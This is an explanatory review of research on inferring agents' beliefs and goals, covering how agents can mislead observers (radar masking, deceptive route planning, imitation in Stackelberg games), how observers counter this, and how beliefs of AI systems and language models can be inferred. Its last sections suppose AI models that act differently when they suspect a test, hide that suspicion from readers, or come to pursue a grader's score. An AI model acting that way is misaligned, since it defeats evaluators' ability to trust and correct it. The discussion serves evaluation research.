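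A real target would measure the responses with errors, so it needs a statistical test. Pattanayak and colleagues let the radar maximise its own utility plus a weight times the probability that its true utility fails this test. They simulated 20 manoeuvres and three kinds of measurement. With the test set at the usual 5% significance level, they found:

| Weight on confusing the target | Chance that the true utility fails the test | Radar's loss of utility |
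|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.050 |

The losses are small, since an undisguised radar in this simulation would get a utility of about 1.2 from each manoeuvre. The search can stop at a local optimum, so the individual rows are approximate and the losses don't rise steadily. The target also had very poor data. Its measurement errors had a standard deviation of about 0.45, while the responses would have averaged about 0.2. A target with better instruments might be harder to confuse.

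The middle column counts only how often the radar's true utility fails the target's test. The test accepts the radar as an optimiser if any utility passes, so the target may still correctly conclude that the radar is optimising something but infer the wrong utility.

The same approach can also hide an agent's budget. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) covers the case where the observer already knows the agent's utility. The agent disguises its budget by exceeding it slightly.

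An agent moving towards a goal can choose a route that hides the goal. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Liu, Yang and colleagues compare two ways to do this on maps with several possible destinations. An ambiguous agent only takes steps that bring it closer to its real goal, and picks whichever of these leaves an observer most unsure which goal it has. An irrational-looking agent mixes in steps that make little sense for any goal. The irrational-looking agent hid its goal better, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the direct one. Both agents still had to reach their goals, so the goals became easier to infer as the agents got closer.

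### Imitating somebody else

The radar tries not to resemble any particular type of agent. An agent may do better by imitating a specific other type, if it knows how the observer would treat that type.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try various strategies and work out the best commitment from the follower's responses. The leader is then the observer, and the follower is the agent.

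Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who chooses one to raid. Black-market prices change, so the poacher may be one of two types, each with a 50% chance. The ranger's payoff doesn't depend on the type:

| | Ranger's payoff | Poacher A's payoff | Poacher B's payoff |
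|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols 1, raid on 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patrols 1, raid on 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Patrols 2, raid on 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patrols 2, raid on 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against poacher A, who values area 1 more, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. A then expects 0 from raiding either area. By the usual convention, an indifferent follower does what suits the leader, so A raids area 1 and the ranger gets 1/2. Against poacher B, the ranger should split her time equally, and she and B both get 0.

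The ranger could find out the poacher's type by patrolling area 1 for 60% of the time, because A would then raid area 1 and B would raid area 2. But if A raids area 2 instead, she mistakes it for B and splits her time equally. A can then raid the valuable area and expect 1 instead of 0. The ranger, who would have averaged 1/4 against honest poachers, gets 0 against both types.

Gan and colleagues show that a leader who ignores the possibility that the follower is imitating someone with different preferences can lose almost everything a careful leader would get. Imitation can also help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. A leader who expects the follower to defect will defect too. If the follower convincingly acts like someone who enjoys cooperating, the leader commits to cooperating, and both get −1.

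Poacher A could only pretend to be B, but in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the follower can invent any payoffs. One example amounts to a negotiation in which the leader demands a share of a gain of 1, and the follower either accepts the rest or takes another offer. If that offer is worth 0.1, a leader who knows this demands 0.9 and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower consistently responds as though the other offer were worth 1, the leader learns to demand nothing, and the follower gets the whole gain.

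To steer the leader to a particular strategy, the follower gives its intended response to that strategy and answers every other strategy with whatever hurts her most. This works exactly when the intended outcome gives the leader at least her maximin value, which is the most she can guarantee whatever the follower does. If it gave her less, she could switch to the strategy that guarantees the maximin. In the haggle her maximin value is 0, so this condition doesn't protect her much.

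A leader can't detect such a follower by checking whether its responses are consistent with each other if they all fit the same false payoffs. Real payoffs divide the leader's possible strategies into flat-sided regions, one for each best response, just as the choices at the racecourse divided the triangle of beliefs. A crude threat can break this pattern. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can find, in polynomial time, invented payoffs that fit the pattern and give it the best result.

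Learning can be a weakness for the follower too. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a follower that estimates the reward from each of its actions and favours any that might turn out to be good. The leader first rewards one action until the follower rates it highly, then switches to a strategy under which that action benefits her but is no longer good for the follower. In a defined class of games, the leader gains more this way than she would from the best fixed commitment against a fully informed follower.

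### Making pretence expensive

The simplest way to deter imitation is to make the imitator lose more than it gains. Looking relaxed saves the worried walker 1.8 a day for five days, or 9 in total, and it gives up only 1 on the first day to do so. If the stallholder extends the trial and asks 2 a day for ten days before she fixes the later price, the worried walker would give up 10 by refusing throughout, which is more than the 9 it would save. It will therefore hire while the relaxed walker refuses, so the stallholder can tell the two types apart.

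This guarantees an honest choice if the observer knows the most that a false impression could be worth, and if the disguise hurts the imitator more than the same behaviour hurts the type it imitates. The trial works because the relaxed walker loses nothing by refusing at 2. A test that hurt both types equally would not tell them apart. The stallholder gives up some income during the trial, because it spends ten days charging the worried walker 2 when the walker would have paid up to 3.

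The ranger can do the same with almost no loss. She announces in advance that she will patrol area 1 three quarters of the time against a poacher who acts like A, and very slightly more than half the time against one who acts like B, which is just enough to make B prefer area 2. To pass for B, a poacher of type A must now raid area 2, as B does. Its expected payoff there is −1/3, so it does better to act like A and get 0. The ranger gives up 0.005 against B and averages 0.2475 overall, compared with 0 if she uses the best single patrol for both types.

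The remedy relies on the imitator having to keep up the imitation. If poacher A could act like B while the ranger was learning and then raid area 1 once she had settled on her patrol, it would get nearly 1 again.

### Changing the stakes

An observer can also look for choices where the immediate stakes are much larger than the value of a false impression. If misleading the observer is worth at most *B*, the agent will never give up more than *B* to do it, so every choice is within *B* of the best one. The observer can use *B* as a tolerance, as it would for an agent that makes small mistakes.

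With *B* = 9, a refusal to hire one umbrella at 2 shows only that 4*p* − 2 is at most 9, which is true whatever the walker believes. Now suppose the walker is hiring umbrellas for a school party of twenty, minds each child getting soaked as much as getting soaked itself, and refuses a price of 40 for all twenty. Then 80*p* − 40 is at most 9, so *p* is at most 61%. The worried walker, whose *p* is 75%, would have hired them. The bound gets tighter as the stakes rise, and we can calculate it without a theory of how the agent is trying to mislead.

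The bound fails if the reward for misleading grows at the same rate. If the stallholder will quote for twenty umbrellas all week, a false impression is worth 180, so the refusal again proves nothing. Large one-off choices are therefore more informative than large repeated ones.

The target can use the same idea against the radar. In the two-measurement example, removing all the room in Afriat's inequalities reduced the radar's utility by 5.7% when one measurement took twice as many resources as the other. If the target can manoeuvre violently enough to make it take ten times as many, the same disguise reduces utility by about 43%. Krishnamurthy discusses how an observer should choose its probes, but the aim there is to overcome noise in the measurements. The observer minimises the chance of mistaking a non-optimiser for an optimiser, while limiting the chance of the reverse error.

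Comparing small and large stakes can also expose the motive. An agent that seems to put the chance of rain at under 50% when hiring for one, but at over 70% when hiring for twenty, may be hiding its beliefs. It may also dislike large risks or think harder about large sums. The comparison only works if the agent can't tell which choices count as evidence. This is a problem with employees who know when the manager is in the building and with AI systems that suspect a test.

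### Promising not to use it

The worried walker hides its belief because the stallholder will use it to raise the price. If she could promise that the later price won't depend on the first choice, the walker would have no reason to pretend, and its choice at 2 would reveal which side of 50% its belief is on. That information would be reliable, and although she couldn't use it to set the later price, she could still use it for something else, such as guessing the weather.

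A partial promise lets the stallholder make some use of what she learns. A worried walker loses 1 by refusing on the first day, so it will choose honestly if refusing would save it no more than 1 over the other five days. The stallholder can therefore let the later price differ by up to 0.2, for example by charging just under 1.3 after a hire and 1.1 after a refusal. If a third of walkers are worried, she averages about 6.5 per walker over the six days, compared with 5.5 under pooling. She would get 6.6 by charging everybody 1.1 from the start and learning nothing, so an observer should first check whether the information is worth the cost of getting honest choices.

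The ranger's announcement is also a promise of this kind, since it fixes in advance what she will do with each thing she might learn. A leader who can commit to such a menu is never worse off than one who ignores the follower's type, because she can always assign the same strategy to every type. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best menu is computationally hard in general, although the leader's problem is easy without deception. The problem becomes easy again if the leader may choose her strategy for each type by lottery and considers only menus that give every type a reason to be honest.

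All of this depends on the agent believing the promise. Once a walker has hired at 2, the stallholder would earn more by breaking her promise and charging 2.9, and the walker knows this. A printed price list might persuade the walker that she will keep her promise, but a friendly assurance probably wouldn't.

### Modelling the motive

An observer who can't change the agent's incentives can still include them in the model. The observer can extend the inverse filter from the awning example by keeping a weight for each combination of belief and motive. Updating the weights then requires working out how likely an agent with each combination would be to produce the observed behaviour, given what that agent would want the observer to think.

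Done correctly, this protects the observer from being misled on average. The stallholder who knows that worried walkers refuse at 2 keeps her estimate at 1/3, whereas a naive one would drop it to zero. But when types pool, no model can tell them apart by their action, and the observer can only recognise that the action is uninformative.

The model also has to be right about what the agent thinks the observer will do, which depends on what the agent thinks the observer knows. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) assume the target doesn't know that the radar is masking anything. They leave the case of a target that does know to future work, and point out that the resulting game may have no single stable solution in which neither side randomises. Their finding that the radar can cause large confusion with small losses therefore applies to an unsuspecting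 observer, the easiest kind to confuse.

Suspicion without a good model can do harm. Liu and colleagues showed parts of routes to 69 people, having told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. The warning didn't save them from the deceptive agents, which still misled them after three quarters of the route. Early on they also misread the honest agent, on average rating some false destination as likelier than the one it was heading straight for, presumably because they took its directness for a bluff. (They were also less accurate than a simple program, and had little at stake, so some of this may be carelessness.)

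An observer who allows for motives of any size has the opposite problem, because a strong enough wish to mislead will explain any action under any belief. The worried walker's refusal fits a belief of 75% only because the walker values a false impression at 1 or more. If the observer can't limit that value, the consistent set grows to include every belief.

In Aumann and Maschler's games, the observer can hold the agent's long-run average payoff down to the height of the string, whatever the agent does and even if the observer never learns which game they are playing. It does this by limiting how much the agent can gain from its secret.

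## Inferring the beliefs of AI systems

An observer of people or animals usually has to rely on whatever choices they happen to make. An AI system can be easier to study because the observer can give it a goal, see its first action, then reset it and give it another goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) worked out how much an observer can learn this way.

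Some AI systems contain an explicit world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. Others have only a policy, a rule that turns a goal and the events so far into the next action. Richens and colleagues proved that if a policy is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can derive a world model from the policy and the goals, calculating how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from the policy and a model of the environment.

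### Finding the switch

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deal with a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes. Next to the robot are a green button and a red button that do nothing. The observer tells the robot to do either of these:

- press the green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

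The robot can't do both, so the first button it presses shows which one it is attempting. If it wants to succeed, it will pick the likelier one. The observer asks again with a higher *k* each time:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The robot switches to green at 7 out of 10, or 70%. The algorithm as printed subtracts half a step first, which gives 65%, but this difference shrinks as the number of pushes grows. Strictly, a perfect robot that switches at 7 could put the chance anywhere from about 65% to 74%. If the goal involved 100 pushes and the robot switched at 70, the range would be about 69.4% to 70.4%.

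The observer only needs to see which button the robot presses, so the robot never has to push the door. The observer can skip most values of *k* by halving the range each time, which takes about seven questions for 100 pushes. To recover the whole world model, the observer repeats this for every situation, action and outcome.

The repeated pushes, like the prices in the umbrella example, let the observer work out how well the robot thinks pushing works. If the observer asked only for the door to be open after the next move, a push would show that the robot thinks pushing works at least as well as any other action, but not how well. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is good only at such immediate goals reveals nothing about the probabilities, because its choices also fit a world in which every action works equally well.

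The proof assumes that the robot can see its situation, that the world has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the robot can get from any state to any other. It also assumes there is no deadline. The robot can therefore always get back to the door for another push, and its chance of success depends only on the door.

### How good the agent has to be

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for some regret. They require the agent to achieve each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate. A robot with δ = 50% may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. If *p* is the true probability and the goal involves *N* pushes, the error in the estimate is at most

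√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ))).

For this robot, that is about 20 percentage points with 10 pushes and 2 points with 1,000. Even an agent that often does much worse than the best possible agent must therefore contain an accurate world model if its failure rate doesn't rise on very long goals.

The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door fell off its hinges on 0.1% of pushes, the error bound for 1,000 pushes would be 0.14 percentage points, which is more than the probability of the accident. The robot could treat the accident as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires.

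The robot's success ties its choices to the truth, so the observer has so far learned as much about the door as about the robot. To recover a belief that may be false, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own world model*. The same questions then recover that model. A robot that thought the door opened on 40% of pushes would switch at 4.

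The rescaling argument doesn't apply here, because the observer sets the goal and both buttons lead to the same prize. But this assumes that the robot cares only about that prize. If it valued success twice as much when the door opened often, it would switch at 8 instead of 7. In the original version, the observer could notice this from the robot's results, because the robot would be choosing a 38% chance of success over a 62% chance. In the version about beliefs, the observer has no such check, because it is trying to infer the robot's own probabilities.

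### Trying it on simulated agents

The experiments used a simpler set of questions, which asked the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The robot has a 2.8% chance of opening the door ten times in a row. It has a 9% chance of failing twice in a row and a 2.7% chance of failing three times. It therefore prefers ten openings to three failures, but not to two. The observer takes the midpoint, 2.5 failures, and solves *p*¹⁰ = (1 − *p*)²·⁵, which gives 72%.

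Richens and colleagues put questions like these to agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned about the world by moving around it at random. These were the average errors in the recovered probabilities, in percentage points:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| 2,000 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
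| 10,000 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Longer goals reduced the error at first, then made almost no difference. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, because each planned with a model it had learned from limited experience. If so, the questions recovered the agents' beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

Every agent also failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still worked well on average. However, the agents all had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that is known to exist. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the theorem, which is about agents built without an explicit model.

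### Agents that act at random or can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The observer looks for the value of *k* at which the robot starts to press green more often than red. The failure rate must be below 50%, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also a little weaker. With 1,000 pushes and a failure rate of 20%, the largest possible error for the sticky door rises from about 1.6 points to 2.2.

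The theorem also holds for an agent that can't fully see its situation, even one to which every state looks the same. For example, a robot in total darkness could wander at random, and with no deadline it would eventually push the door as often as it needed to. The only decision that requires any knowledge is which button to press at the start.

Cifuentes points out that such a robot could achieve its goal without ever finding out. If the observer instead set goals in terms of what the robot can see, a robot that saw no differences between situations could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the door. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result fail. The extension is therefore weakest for the goals people would normally give a machine, which have deadlines and outcomes the machine can check.

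### Two world models that fit the same record

Knowing what an AI system believes about its usual surroundings may not be enough to predict what it will do when those surroundings change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B.

They assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each treatment does in the hospital where it trained. The hospital has five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure. Two world models make the same predictions for the hospital but different ones for the new patients:

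| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers in the hospital on | With the second drug, model 1: recovers on | With the second drug, model 2: recovers on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Poor | neither | B | A |
| **Recovery rate on A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Recovery rate on B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

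Under both models, the AI prescribes B in the hospital. With the second drug, an AI with model 1 still prescribes B, while one with model 2 switches to A. The observer can't work out which model the AI has from more hospital records, because both models fit all of them.

The record is still informative about patients whose blood pressure was already good, since the second drug changes nothing for them. They are 40% of all patients, and half of them recover on A while all of them recover on B. Any number of the other 60% could recover once their blood pressure is fixed, so the overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% on A and from 40% to 100% on B. The advantage of B over A could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points.

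The observer can rule out a decision when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. To rule out A, the observer needs

share with good pressure who recover on B > share with good pressure who recover on A + share with poor pressure.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails for every alternative, some world model that fits the record makes the decision optimal. In the example, the condition would hold if more than two thirds of patients already had good blood pressure. If fewer than half did, it could never hold, however much better B looked. An observer therefore learns most about changes that make a common situation universal, and least about changes to a situation the AI has rarely met.

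Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the hospital may be wrong by up to 10% on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, B's advantage could be anywhere from about −55 to +88 points. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured recovery in at least 90% of the patients who recover, the range is −64 to +82. If nothing links the AI's goal to the measured one, the range is −100 to +100, and the observer learns nothing. The same happens if the AI is told that blood pressure works differently in the new hospital but not how.

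### What the AI thinks about harm and fairness

Someone may also want to know whether an AI thinks its decisions are harmful or unfair. Bellot and colleagues define harm and unfairness by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Treatment B harms a patient, compared with treatment A, if the patient doesn't recover on B but would have recovered on A. The record can't show how many such patients there are, because each patient gets only one treatment.

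Behaviour can still set limits on perceived harm. In the hospital, every patient with good blood pressure recovers on B, so B harms none of them. Patients with poor blood pressure who recover on A make up 20% of all patients. The record doesn't show how many of them B would have cured, so the AI may believe that B harms anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. If A had cured 90% and B only 60%, the AI would have to believe that B harmed at least 30%. (The formula printed in the paper gives the range for a different group, the patients who would recover on either treatment.) The claim in Bellot and colleagues' introduction that an observer can't infer perceived harm from behaviour alone is true only of the exact figure.

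Perceived fairness is much harder to infer. By their definition, a decision is fair to somebody if it would have had the same expected result had that person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Suppose 70% of the women who get a treatment recover. To judge whether this is fair, the AI needs a belief about how many of those women would have recovered if they had been men. The record puts no limit on that number, so the gap between the two recovery rates could be anything from −70 to +30 points. A gap of zero always fits the record, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the AI thinks it is being unfair. Large gaps also fit, so the observer can't conclude that the AI thinks it is close to being fair either.

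### Why the two results are compatible

One of these papers concludes that an observer can recover an AI's world model from its behaviour, and the other concludes that an observer often can't. Richens and Everitt worked on both. The results don't conflict, because the first paper uses "world model" in a weaker sense than the second.

The button questions recover how likely each outcome is after each action. An observer who put such questions to the medical AI would learn how often it expects patients to have good blood pressure and recover on each treatment. The two models in the table give the same frequencies but differ on whether improving a patient's blood pressure would change the effect of the treatment, which is a causal question about two things that occur together. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment without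 knowing which of two simultaneous facts causes the other, but it needs to know this to cope with changes to the environment.

The observer could learn more if the AI could give the second drug itself. The questions could then include goals such as curing more than seven of ten patients with B and the second drug together, and the two models would lead to different answers. This would require the AI to pursue such goals competently, or at least consistently with its own beliefs.

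### Do language models act on beliefs?

A language model can state a probability and make a decision, but the two answers may not reflect a common belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could explain both.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked three questions about how likely the answer was and thirteen that required a decision. Most of the decisions came in sets of three that should have the same answer, such as:

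- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Decide about screening, if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise.

An agent that maximises its expected score should say yes to each of these if it thinks the disease is at least 33.3% likely. Other sets put the threshold at 20%, 10% or 5%. A model that takes the bet for a gain of 4 but not for a gain of 2 should therefore think the disease is between 20% and 33.3% likely.

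Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had one hidden number, the supposed belief, that made every "yes" more or less likely. They inferred this number from the decisions and used it to predict the stated likelihoods, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

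A formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything, so its predictions on questions the researchers left out of the fitting are better evidence. For the strongest models, the formula's predictions remained accurate when the wording of the decision, the subject, or both were new. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance, nearly as much as all the other answers together.

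Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision worded differently, so an observer who watched only their bets would have underestimated the probabilities they believed. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also explain this. Their method can't fully separate a model's beliefs from the certainty it needs before acting, because it uses the model's own stated probabilities to set the scale for its beliefs. A model that always stated half the probability it believed would look like one that needed less certainty before acting.

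### When the stated belief leaves something out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests the stated probability more strictly. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses only some of them. If 45% of the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill and only 20% of the others do, the model must have used information that its stated 30% left out. The observer doesn't need to know the model's utilities, because any near-rational agent that believed 30% in every case would have no way to pick out the sicker patients.

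The researchers ran this test on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using diagnoses of heart disease, of diabetes, and of children with fever or crying. All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed, but the stated probabilities often left out only a little information. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6% on average for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

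A second test checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one, Llama on fever. A model that passes both tests behaves just like some near-rational agent that believes what the model states, but the model could still be misreporting. If it halved every probability before stating it, it would still pass both tests, because its reports would keep all the information and the right order.

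These failures do not necessarily contradict Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number explains most of what a capable model does, because the two studies tested different numbers. The failures concern a probability that the model stated once, in a separate conversation from the decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from many answers, which averages out the noise in each. When they ran a similar test for missing information, the inferred beliefs of capable models usually left out little. Their test is easier to pass, however, because the inferred belief is partly based on the decision that the test examines.

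A model's beliefs may also differ between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If a model reaches 20% in one conversation and 40% in another, the first probability will be a poor guide to a decision in the second conversation, even if the model acts on its belief both times. An observer who wants to explain a particular decision should therefore ask for the model's probability after the same reasoning that preceded the decision.

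### Changing a belief to find an objective

Many AI developers train models by having a grader, often another program, score their answers. A model whose goal is to help its users will usually act like one whose goal is a high score, because the grader usually rewards helpful answers. To tell the two apart, the observer has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the users want.

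For example, the observer could take versions of a model from different stages of one training run and teach each that its grader wants one thing and its users another. If later versions did what the grader wanted more often, that would suggest that training had made them care more about their score.

This reverses most of the methods described so far, which take the objective as known and solve for the belief. It works only if every version accepts the new belief to the same degree. Suppose a model values the grader's approval at 1 and the users' approval at 0.5, and suspects that the grader may want the same thing as the users. It will side with the grader only if it is at least 75% sure of what it was taught, so two versions with the same objective will act differently if one is 70% sure and the other 80%. To attribute a change in behaviour to the objective, the observer needs separate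 evidence that the later versions weren't just more convinced.

### Better aims or a suspected test

Suppose an observer gives an older and a newer model the same security exercise, in which each can attack someone else's software. The newer model attacks less often, but its output also more often describes the exercise as a test.

The newer model may have better aims, or it may have the same aims as the older one but a different belief about whether it is being tested. If each model gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 4 if it attacks during a test, it will attack when it thinks the chance of a test is below 20%. The older model might put the chance at 10% and attack, while the newer one puts it at 30% and doesn't. If the newer model later became convinced that it wasn't being tested, it would attack too, whereas a model with better aims would not.

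Suspicion could also have the opposite effect. A model that would never hurt a real person might attack because it thinks the target is part of a harmless exercise. The observer could tell the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If the model still attacked just as often, it might not care, or it might not believe the observer. Asking it separately whether such an attack would be harmful wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the answer wouldn't reveal what the model believed about the target during the attack.

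Researchers could look only at the runs in which the newer model didn't mention a test. If it still attacked less often than the older one, that would be some evidence of better aims. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, and one that knows its words are being read may have a reason not to mention its suspicion.
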